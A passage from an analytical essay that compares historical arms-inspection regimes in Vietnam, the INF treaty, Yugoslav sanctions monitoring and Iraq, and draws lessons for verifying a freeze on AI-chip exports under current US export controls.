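India's vote was decisive, so the commission's conclusions also depended on Indian foreign policy. Canadian diplomats struggled to recall any Polish vote against North Vietnam, while Canada did sometimes vote to censure the South. India tried to avoid provoking Hanoi, and after its 1962 war with China it also wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, one of Hanoi's main backers. In 1963 Canadian and Indian officials completed a legal report on the North's subversion of the South, but India refused to release it for two years. When American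 bombing began in February 1965, India sided with Poland on a special report, and Canada attached a minority statement. These are Canadian accounts of Indian motives, and an Indian delegate might have described the same votes as even-handed.

The next obstacle was that the commission reported to the Geneva Conference's co-chairs, Britain and the Soviet Union, which supported opposite sides. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 July 1962 vol 663 cc44-5W* (1962), a British member of parliament pointed out that the commission had complained of being "persistently denied" the right to inspect in South Vietnam since December 1961. The government answered that it had already suggested a joint appeal to North and South to cooperate, but that Moscow had not responded. In a note printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 July 1962 vol 663 cc114-7W* (1962), the Soviet government blamed the situation on American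 violations. The co-chairs could not agree on what to do with the report, which Poland had no power to block.

Some arrivals were not secret, so better inspection would not have helped. The commission objected to the Temporary Equipment Recovery Mission, an American military unit in South Vietnam. In 1957 the American embassy considered several responses, including "virtually ignoring" the complaints. *Telegram From the Ambassador in Vietnam (Durbrow) to the Department of State* deals with another embarrassment, a finding by American government auditors that the unit was engaged in training. The commission recommended that the unit leave by June 1959. Its next report moved the date to 31 December 1960, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 May 1960 vol 623 cc6-7W* (1960).

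The reports also came out less often. A bibliography at Clemson University lists eleven interim reports between 1954 and 1961, of which the third covered two months and the eleventh thirteen. In March 1965 North Vietnam said it could no longer protect the inspectors from American air attacks, and all seven northern teams left.

Together, majority voting and the Indian chair produced a public finding that the commission in Korea could not have made, but they did not reduce the flow of weapons. Neither change would have been enough alone. Korea's four members, two from each camp, could still have tied under majority voting, and India, Canada and Poland would have published little against North Vietnam under a strict unanimity rule. The mobile teams changed very little, because they could not use their right to patrol the frontier without the cooperation of the government that controlled it.

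### Paris, 1973: a freeze on half the country

The Paris Agreement of 27 January 1973 ended the American part of the war and set up a new inspectorate, the International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS). Its members were Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland. The chair rotated among them, and every report needed all four votes.

Article 7 barred new troops, weapons and war material from South Vietnam. It allowed piece-for-piece replacement "of the same characteristics and properties". The freeze did not cover the North, so China and the Soviet bloc could lawfully ship tanks to Hanoi. A tank violated the freeze only when it crossed into the South. A freeze on AI chips that covered mainland China but left out Hong Kong would have a similar gap.

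Under the protocols reproduced in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (2001), replacement weapons could enter only through points chosen by the two South Vietnamese parties, the Saigon government and the communist Provisional Revolutionary Government. The parties had fifteen days to agree on the points. Each was to have the same number, and only the party that controlled a point could use it. The communist side had little reason to hurry, since its supplies already came overland and a designated point would have exposed them to inspection.

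The ICCS was supposed to have more than fifty teams, not counting those for prisoner releases. Twelve had fixed bases at ports, an airfield and places near the land frontiers, and up to six more could go to newly chosen entry points. The commission could investigate without a request if it had adequate grounds. But each team had to act as a single body with all four countries present, so any one country could stop a team from working by staying away.

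Kramer reported in *Vietnam Peace Teams Get Along Fairly Well, Can't Get Organized*, a Wall Street Journal article from early 1973, that only the seven regional centres were operating, while the local teams waited for the joint military commission. At Phan Thiet the four delegations got on well but decided little. They watched through binoculars from their hilltop headquarters as South Vietnamese planes bombed communist positions in the valley.

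Inspectors worked only at points of entry used by one side. Le Gro writes in *Vietnam* (1985) that the Polish and Hungarian members manned only the entry points into South Vietnam that the United States used, and that American shipments were meticulously documented as replacements. His account calls for some caution, because he was an American colonel on the military staff in Saigon at the time and strongly sympathised with the South.

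The ICCS's unanimity rule went further than the one in Korea. If the four members disagreed, the ICCS could forward their separate views to the parties, but under the protocol "these shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". Had this rule applied in 1962, the finding against North Vietnam would have been issued only as the opinions of Canada and India, giving any government that wanted to ignore it an easy excuse.

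### Why Canada left

Canada had joined on condition that it could leave if the ICCS proved ineffective. In March 1973 its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, told an American official that there was little support at home for staying. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* lists the reasons, which included Canada's unhappy experience on the earlier commissions and a belief that the communist side would get what it wanted by any means necessary. On 27 March Sharp agreed that Canada would stay another 60 days, according to *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973).

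By May the American embassy in Ottawa expected Canada to leave. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1083 From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State* says that Canada would want clear evidence that the situation was improving or likely to improve, and doubts that even the wish to keep the peace machinery intact would carry much weight. Sharp announced the withdrawal on 30 May. In Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973), he said that a peace observation team's only hope was that both parties meant what they had agreed to. Valour Canada's *Vietnam Ceasefire Enforcement* reports over 18,000 ceasefire violations during Canada's six months, a figure that covers much more than arms imports.

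Iran took Canada's place and met the same difficulties. The ICCS also depended on the parties for money, since each of the four was supposed to pay 23 per cent of its running costs. In September 1974 AP reported that the ICCS was close to collapse, partly because North Vietnam and the Vietcong had refused to pay. It had completed only two of its major tasks, supervising the American withdrawal and the prisoner exchange, both of which the parties had wanted.

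### What the overland routes did to the counts

In 1959, North Vietnam had begun building the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of tracks and roads mostly through Laos. A separate commission with the same three members supervised Laos, but its last interim report covered the period to May 1958. The fourteen fixed teams in Vietnam could have inspected every declared crate at their posts without seeing anything that came down the trail.

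Traffic increased after the 1973 ceasefire. Le Gro reports that more than 75,000 replacement soldiers entered South Vietnam that year, mostly through Laos. That was about half the northern force already there, which the Americans estimated at 145,000 to 160,000. Dong Ha, just south of the old demilitarized zone, became a major entry point for military supplies, and the North Vietnamese improved the Laos route with paved roads and concrete bridges. All these figures come from the American side.

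A count of arrivals at the supervised entry points in 1973 would therefore have included American cargo and almost none of North Vietnam's. The more carefully the United States declared its shipments, the more it would have looked like the only importer. The record in Korea had a similar bias, since the UN Command had reported far more of its shipments than North Korea had. A chip inspectorate that counted only declared shipments at airports would have the same problem, because its totals would partly reflect how honestly each importer declared its shipments.

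More inspection sites alone would not have fixed this. The 1973 protocol assigned teams to Lao Bao, Ben Het and Duc Co, all near the border with Laos or Cambodia, and one to Gio Linh, to cover the area south of the demarcation line. These teams were close to the right roads, but they depended on whoever controlled those roads for access and protection, and the North's army held much of the area.

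A unanimous report probably would not have changed much either. Washington already knew about the traffic from its own reconnaissance flights, although these became less frequent and missed the destinations of some large units in late 1974. In January 1973, the American negotiator Henry Kissinger was asked how the agreement would restrict the northern forces already in the South. He replied that another clause would not help if the other side did not intend to keep it. American bombing was the only realistic means of enforcement, and Congress prohibited further bombing of Cambodia from 15 August 1973. North Vietnam captured Phuoc Long province in December 1974, possibly in part to test the American response. The United States did not respond, and South Vietnam fell in April 1975.

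## 1988 to 2003: factory gates, sanctions borders and Iraq

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave their inspectors a much narrower task than the commissions in Korea and Indochina, which had tried to watch long frontiers from a handful of posts. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, both countries promised to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to build no more. To check part of the production ban, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories around the clock for up to 13 years.

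### Votkinsk and Magna

Twenty-four Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people, on 2 July 1988. Workers at its plant had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and were still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

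The Americans could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. They could measure any departing railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, then X-ray it with a machine called CargoScan to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have the end of its canister opened.

Opening eight canisters a year would have been a weak check on small-scale cheating. If 80 canisters had left in a year and one had held an SS-20, the inspectors would have had a one in ten chance of opening it. If 20 had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 91 per cent. Scanning every railcar would remove this weakness, and the United States did not consider its inspections fully operational until CargoScan was running.

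The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The inspectors watched every vehicle that left, but most were too small to hold a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The United States had to declare any vehicle big enough to hold one and send it down a special road to the inspection area, where the Soviets checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres.

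This size limit made a busy gate manageable. A missile stage would not fit in a car, so the inspectors could safely ignore cars. But an AI chip would fit in a briefcase, so an inspector at a similar gate would have to search everyone.

The first inspection team at Votkinsk had little more than clipboards and took nearly ten months to install its control centre, according to *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors*, an article in The American Conservative. The inspectors gave up on rail scales, which were too complex and hard to maintain. CargoScan took longest because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, the finished equipment and the operating procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The host therefore had several chances to delay the most important instrument without openly refusing an inspection.

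### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

In late February 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's operating procedures, its X-ray safety and the Americans' plans for storing its magnetic tapes. According to a day-by-day account by the Federation of American Scientists, the officials announced on 1 March that a railcar carrying a missile would leave the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it measured and asked for a scan. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The two sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it while their governments talked.

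On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were moving the railcar out immediately and would send out others without scans. Peterson could not stop them. He declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He also ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars with missiles left that day after inspection by hand, but without a scan.

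US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Each government sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days they agreed on changes to the machine that met the Soviet concerns without making it less useful. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

Peterson was in a much better position than the team that visited Uiju airfield in 1953. He had seen the cargo himself, and when the Soviets blocked one treaty right, he could use another. He reported directly to his own government, without needing a Soviet officer's approval. The Soviets also had inspectors at Magna who needed American cooperation, and Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how those colleagues were being treated. The power to seize the railcar would have gained an inspector little, since the Soviet Union was probably entitled to own the missile inside.

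The inspectors did not need much freedom of movement either. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse on the American team, wrote in 1992 that its 30 members lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving. The Soviets often refused. Such rules would have crippled an inspection in North Korea, but the team at Votkinsk only had to watch the gate.

Inspectors at the gate could not tell whether the Soviet Union was making SS-20s somewhere else. The treaty allowed short-notice inspections of other declared sites, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Satellites and other intelligence had to cover undeclared sites. The US government's International Information Programs counted 851 American inspections of all kinds over the 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. When the regime ended in May 2001, the Russians were due to leave Magna, but the Arms Control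 Association noted that an American team would stay at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. Both governments had found monitoring at the factory gate tolerable enough to include it in another agreement.

### Customs advisers around Yugoslavia

On 30 May 1992, because of the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Medicine and food were exempt. Neighbouring states had to enforce the ban along borders busy with ordinary commerce, and they asked for help.

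The help came from Sanctions Assistance Missions, small teams of foreign customs officers. The first three began work in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in October 1992. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later also listed missions in Albania, Croatia, Ukraine and Macedonia. The officers advised the host countries' customs services but could not seize anything themselves.

Officers at a border post could check only one stage of a journey, so an officer in Hungary could not tell whether a lorry with papers for Macedonia would get there or stop in Serbia. To help with such cases, the missions had a communications centre in Brussels, known as SAMCOMM, with a staff of 26 by March 1995. CORDIS's *Information technology (IT) support to the Sanctions Assistance Mission Communication Centre* describes the centre's database and the satellite messaging network that linked it to the teams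 in the field. Officers could send in the details of a suspicious consignment, and the centre could follow up with other customs services and report to the UN sanctions committee. The Security Council added a specific ban on diverting shipments to Serbia in April 1993.

The advisers had no enforcement powers, but others nearby could stop a shipment. Local customs officers controlled the posts, eight patrol boats worked the Danube, and Western warships checked every vessel entering or leaving the Adriatic and diverted suspect ones to Italian harbours. The navies were authorised to use force but never needed to.

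Officials from 29 countries reviewed the results in Copenhagen in June 1996. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Copenhagen Round Table on United Nations Sanctions* (1996) calls the sanctions "remarkably effective" and suggests that they may have been the main reason Belgrade accepted a peace agreement in November 1995. Many of those officials had helped to run the system, and their report does not estimate how much contraband got through. An embargo that lets some goods through can still do enough economic damage to change a government's policy, but a freeze on AI chips would have to meet a stricter standard because its purpose is to keep the chips out.

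### Observers on the Serbia–Bosnia border

The Bosnian Serbs rejected a peace plan in the summer of 1994, and on 4 August President Slobodan Milosevic's government in Belgrade closed its border with their territory to everything except food, clothing and medicine. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *International Conference on Former Yugoslavia-mission (ICFY-mission)* describes this as a political gesture to win relief from the embargo on Yugoslavia. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, the five countries leading the peace talks, insisted on observers. Belgrade agreed to a civilian mission under the International Conference on the Former Yugoslavia, a negotiating body run jointly by the UN and the European Union.

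The observers stood beside Yugoslav customs officers, looked into vehicles, and supervised the loading of aid lorries and then sealed them. Only the Yugoslav authorities could turn back a vehicle or confiscate its load.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 943 (1994)* tied the first sanctions relief to the mission's work. Once the Conference's two co-chairmen certified that Belgrade was closing the border effectively, the Council would suspend for 100 days its bans on passenger flights, a ferry to Italy, and sporting and cultural exchanges. The co-chairmen had to report every 30 days. If the Secretary-General reported that Belgrade was not keeping the border closed, the relief would end on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

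This was a clever way to avoid the deadlocks in Korea and Indochina, because no country could spare Belgrade the penalty by blocking a vote. Keeping the relief after an adverse report would have required a new decision, which any permanent member of the Council could veto.

It also put great pressure on the co-chairmen who signed the certificate, because they were mediators and needed Milosevic to help them end the war. In June 1995, after threats to American observers had led Washington to keep them away from the crossings, an internal US paper released by the CIA (1995) warned that the mission might collapse, along with a major part of American diplomatic strategy. A damning report would have carried a similar risk.

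The mission certified compliance from the start, including in months when it recorded clear violations. The UN Security Council's *Operations of the International Conference on the Former Yugoslavia Mission* (1994) reports that ten lorries drove round a checkpoint in Montenegro on 13 October 1994 and three more got into Bosnia on 21 October. The mission then had 118 people, who worked 12-hour shifts to cover the main crossings day and night. Its coordinator, Bo Pellnäs, acknowledged the violations but concluded that Belgrade was still meeting its commitment, partly because of measures it had promised to take.

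By March 1995 the mission had 194 people at 19 crossings. Then governments stopped paying their contributions on time. The mission had only 152 people left by mid-May and had to leave three remote crossings without observers for three weeks.

The UN Security Council's *Operations of the International Conference on the Former Yugoslavia's Mission* (1995) describes many violations that the observers caught. On 4 May they checked the wires on a Red Cross lorry before removing its seals and found that somebody had cut and rejoined one. The lorry held 25 tons of cement instead of flour. The driver admitted that he had stopped at another warehouse after the officials sealed his load. Yugoslav customs opened 102 cases in April and confiscated more than 22 tons of petrol and diesel. At Metaljka, however, observers repeatedly watched people carry goods such as beer round the back of the post on foot,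 and the local police took no effective action.

Belgrade had good reason to be strict where observers were looking, because the Security Council could use the next round of sanctions relief to demand improvements. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 970 (1995)* pressed Belgrade to prosecute suspected violators and to seal crossings when the mission asked.

### What the observers missed

The most damaging assessment is the CIA's *Inter-Serbian Sanctions*, a secret memorandum dated 23 June 1995. It put the border at 340 miles, with 125 known crossings, most of them minor. Even 200 observers could not have verified that it was closed, and the mission probably needed 300 to 400 to make a significant difference. Meanwhile, the Serbian interior ministry was helping to send the Bosnian Serb army 60 to 100 tons of munitions a week, some of them made at a factory in the Serbian town of Valjevo.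 The ministry kept its lorries out of the observers' sight.

100 tons would fill about four lorries, judging by the load of cement. An observer could inspect thousands of cars honestly and well without coming across any of those lorries.

These figures come from intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and the surviving copy has gaps. The mission had already looked into similar claims. In April 1995 it heard that 50 to 60 lorries carrying rocket launchers and other heavy weapons had crossed near Sremska Raca the month before, but its observers had been at that crossing 24 hours a day and had seen nothing. They also checked reports of secret pontoon bridges and found no evidence of any. But the mission's method could not have ruled out the CIA's account. It relied on what its own people had seen or verified, and its certificates also cited "the absence of any contrary information from the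 air", so hiding the lorries successfully would have helped to produce a favourable certificate.

The two also disagreed about the "ant trade", in which individuals smuggled small amounts across the border. The mission considered it insignificant, but the CIA thought it was a primary source of non-military violations because so many cars, buses and tractors crossed every day.

Aircraft were even harder to check. From October 1994, UN military observers at Belgrade airport reported more than 100 unexplained radar contacts that looked like helicopters crossing the border. In February 1995 the Croatian news agency Hina quoted a UN spokesman as saying that Dutch peacekeepers had seen helicopters crossing from Serbia. Four analysts, from France, Russia, Britain and the United States, reviewed the radar tapes that spring. The airport had to keep tapes for only 30 days, some were faulty, and the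 team viewed just 24 of the 41 traces it had asked for. The UN Security Council's *Inquiry into unexplained radar traces* (1995) concluded that some unauthorised flights might have taken place, but that radar alone could not prove or disprove this, and that the mission could not monitor the air border effectively. Routine reuse of the tapes was enough to destroy evidence, even without tampering. An agreement on chips would need to set how long data centres and shippers must keep their logs.

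The closure did have an effect. The CIA judged that trade with the Bosnian Serbs was probably below its level before August 1994, that many of their factories were working at 10 to 15 per cent of capacity, and that their army was short of fuel and money. Milosevic wanted to put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs without letting them lose, and the CIA thought he enforced the closure just strictly enough for the certificates to continue. The government cooperated extensively with the observers but was also the main smuggler.

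### Iraq before 1991: a correct inventory and a hidden programme

Nuclear inspectors had learned a similar lesson in Iraq. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. Its inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material against the accounts, and the figures agreed. At the same time, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at large undeclared plants elsewhere.

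The inspectors had counted accurately when checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but the rules gave them few practical ways to find out whether it was complete. The IAEA was allowed to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used that right to look for a secret programme, and it would have needed some reason to suspect one.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest, and inspectors from both could go wherever they chose.

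In June 1991, acting on intelligence from governments, an IAEA team tried to enter a military site at Fallujah. Iraqi guards kept it out, but the inspectors photographed lorries leaving with enrichment equipment while soldiers fired over their heads. In September another team found papers on bomb design, and Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors could not arrest anybody, but they had photographs, documents and the backing of a Security Council that had just authorised a war.

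The IAEA then began to change how it inspected other countries. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which binds only the states that agree to add it to their existing inspection arrangements. Those states must declare far more than their nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit additional places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. States must also report exports of listed equipment, and the IAEA can ask the receiving state to confirm them. The IAEA uses all this to judge whether a country as a whole is hiding anything.

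In the hypothetical country with 100,000 declared chips, inspectors following the old approach would count those chips, while those following the new one would check whether the country had another data centre.

### Matching the supplier's notice with the machine

Iraq still needed machine tools, pumps and chemicals for civilian industry, many of which could also help to make weapons. Security Council resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996, set up a system to track these imports. When a company planned to sell a listed item to Iraq, its government and Iraq each had to notify a joint office of UNSCOM and the IAEA. Inspectors could examine the item when it arrived or where Iraq said it would use it, and return later to check that it was still there. The resolution specified that the system was for sharing information and was not an international licensing scheme.

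Having two notices made each more useful because inspectors could compare them. If only the supplier's government reported a precision lathe, inspectors knew to ask where it was. If only Iraq reported one, the supplier's government owed an explanation. A smuggled lathe would appear in neither notice, but inspectors might still find it in a workshop and notice that it matched no record. American export filings for AI chips would be harder to match because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, they add up past shipments and do not show what is on a site today.

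The import checks depended on inspectors inside Iraq, who left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. The IAEA made a short visit each January from 2000 to 2002 to check Iraq's declared nuclear material, but inspections under the Security Council's resolutions did not resume until November 2002. Contractors remained at several border posts to confirm the arrival of goods under the UN's oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian supplies. They had no authority over other cargo, so smugglers could drive past them.

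After inspections resumed, Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines despite the embargo. Border controls had not stopped the engines, but inspectors had learned of them. In March, inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March 2003 that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government had argued that aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but the IAEA found that they fitted Iraq's explanation that they were for artillery rockets. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

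The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in its main 2004 report that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions. It also judged that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Iraq did not revive the weapons programmes that mattered most, but for years it evaded the import controls and bought a good deal of conventional military equipment, using front companies and help from people and officials in neighbouring countries.

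It is hard to say how much credit the import monitoring deserves. Sanctions had cut Iraq's income, bombing and earlier inspections had destroyed much of its equipment, and the Survey Group thought Saddam Hussein's first priority was getting the sanctions lifted. The system under resolution 1051 ran in full for only about two years.

Iraq had also made its compliance harder to prove by secretly destroying many of its banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present. Later inspectors could not account for the difference between what it had once owned and what was left, and in 2003 some governments took the missing items as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. A country that scrapped failed AI chips without a witness could face the same suspicion.

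### Few exits, a cooperating host or a body ready to act

| Condition | Votkinsk, 1988–2001 | Serbia–Bosnia border, 1994–1996 | Iraq, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the goods | Yes, by scan or by opening the canister | Usually, if observers saw the load | Often, though many goods also had civilian uses |
| Cover every route | Yes for one plant, no for the rest of the country | No, with observers at 19 of about 125 crossings at best | No at the borders; wide coverage inside Iraq, except from 1998 to 2002 |
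| Access without warning | Constant watch at the gate, no entry to the plant | Good at the crossings, poor away from them | Anywhere on paper, with frequent obstruction |
| Report without a veto | Yes | Yes, but mediators signed the certificates | Yes |
| Someone acts | Yes, within weeks in 1990 | Automatic penalty, never used | Yes in 1991; divided later |

Having few exits helped a great deal at Votkinsk, where missiles had to leave by rail through a gate that the Americans watched continuously. Magna had hundreds of vehicles a week, but the size limit reduced the number that inspectors had to check. Monitors on the Serbian border had neither advantage. Iraq's borders were also porous, but inspectors there could look for smuggled items at their destination.

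A host's general helpfulness is a less reliable guide to whether inspections will work than what it allows inspectors to see for themselves. Soviet officials argued over the X-ray machine for weeks, but the inspections still worked. Iraq lied and obstructed, but inspectors uncovered its nuclear programme anyway. The Belgrade government was polite, gave observers freedom of movement and confiscated tons of petrol. At the same time, according to CIA evidence, its interior ministry helped to ship munitions and hid the lorries from the observers.

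Having a body ready to act helped in 1990 and 1991, when ministers or the Security Council responded quickly to a blocked inspection. On the Serbian border, the threat of automatic penalties probably made Belgrade stricter, but it also meant that an honest adverse report would do the mediators more harm. The readiness of the United States and its allies to use force helped get inspectors back into Iraq, but in 2003 they invaded without waiting for the inspectors to finish or accepting what they had found.

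The Iraqi case is the most encouraging for a freeze on goods that can cross a border almost anywhere, because inspectors did not have to catch every lorry. A bomb programme needs large buildings, specialised equipment and years of work, all of which leave traces. A big data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find, more like the munitions lorries from Valjevo.

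## Since 2022: how AI chips reach their buyers, and why no list of ports covers them

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The American rules name no ports of entry, whereas the Korean armistice named ten and the Geneva agreement on Vietnam fourteen. They instead specify a class of chips, a list of countries and, since November 2026, a class of data-centre customers, and sellers must work out whether a sale needs a licence.

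### What somebody has to check, and where

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter had to know how powerful a chip was and where it was going. BIS measures a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. In October 2023 BIS replaced a test of how fast chips exchange data with a test of performance density, which is TPP relative to chip size. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop goods reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

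The rules came to cover companies as well as places. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, even before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. To tell whether a sale to a genuine address in Malaysia was lawful, somebody therefore had to find out who owned the buyer.

The American laboratory test required for China-bound H200s since January 2026 works much like a fixed port. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the laboratory choose a sample instead of testing every chip. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to send the same chips to China from outside the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to travel to America before a seller can lawfully ship it to China. The laboratories could keep a good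 count of lawful exports, but smuggled chips would never pass through them.

How the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies depends partly on who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered recipients that report monthly. For data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the threshold is 12 million TPP, which is roughly 750 H100s or about 94 eight-chip servers. Sites that operate as a single pool are counted together. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the chip supplier is presumed to have known that it needed a licence.

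An inspector can easily count 94 servers but cannot tell by looking at them whether the user is a bank in Kuala Lumpur or an AI developer in Beijing.

### From a design in California to a rack in Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders H200s from a local reseller. Nvidia designs the chip in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Companies including South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that these stacks sit beside the logic die inside the package and feed it data. TSMC joins the logic die and the memory in a packaging process called CoWoS.

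A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte then installs eight of these packages in a server. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, but this server goes through a distributor and then the reseller. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

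| Step | Who holds the main records | Whose local law applies | Do the billing and delivery addresses differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | There is nothing to deliver yet |
| Memory | The memory makers | Mostly South Korea | Often, because the memory goes to a packaging plant |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | Often, because Nvidia pays but a server maker may receive the chips |
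| Server assembly | The server maker, which can match chips to servers by serial number | The country where the factory stands | Often, if a head office pays and a warehouse abroad takes delivery |
| Distributor | The distributor and its freight company | The countries it ships from and to | Often |
| Reseller | The reseller, sometimes a very small firm | The country where it trades | Often, and the named buyer may be a front |
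| Data centre | The operator, which has the inventory and the customer list | The host country | The servers are at the delivery address, but the user may be abroad |

American law can apply at each of these steps. The United States uses foreign direct product rules to control some goods made abroad with American technology or software. Whether they apply depends on the product and on its destination, use or user (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS added to these rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). A Malaysian reseller can therefore break American law without dealing with anybody in America. BIS can fine the reseller from Washington, but prosecutors would need an arrest and usually an extradition to put its manager on trial.

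Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. Once a chip is resold, therefore, the company with the best technical records no longer has the legal duty to follow it.

An exporter must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. A server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so American export records do not include it, and the commercial papers stay with companies in Asia. To remedy this, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that BIS require companies to notify it of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

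Chip sales routinely involve different addresses, so a mismatch is weak evidence of smuggling. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (AEOW/INPACT, 2025) traced A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. A Vietnamese company then sent some of them to a firm in Suzhou, China. An inspector who saw only the first sale would have found a supplier in Singapore and a delivery in Vietnam, but nothing about Suzhou.

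In the preamble to the November rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says that a sale "for" a Chinese company includes one in which that company bought the chips directly or indirectly, even if they went to somebody else. It also includes a sale to a data centre where the Chinese company uses more than half the computing power.

### Ten thousand chips and the weapons of 1953

Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's own server of this type weighs about 170 kilograms when packed for shipping, so the whole order weighs roughly 213 tonnes and takes up 1,250 pallets if each holds one server. That is about the weight of seven of the T-34 tanks that North Korea used in the war. By weight, the order would need three aircraft that carry 100 tonnes each.

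Nvidia also sells chips of this generation on plug-in cards, which are much easier to move because each weighs a little over a kilogram. Ten thousand cards would weigh about 12 tonnes, less than half the load of cement that observers found in a Red Cross lorry on the Serbian border.

An officer at Manpo in 1953 could recognise a tank without opening many crates. Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles also had few lawful buyers in Korea, and the armies that received them ran their own supply lines. AI servers look like other servers, and private companies buy them for ordinary business and send them by commercial carrier. They also have civilian uses that a MiG-15 did not, so an importer who says an H200 server is for a hospital may be telling the truth.

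Chips have some advantages for inspectors. Every chip has a serial number, so the piece-for-piece replacement rule that caused so much trouble in Korea could work if someone recorded the numbers at the start. The United States also wants to know where Nvidia's chips go and can demand records from the company, whereas the Soviet Union was arming North Korea and did not want to help inspectors find its aircraft.

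### What a customs declaration reveals

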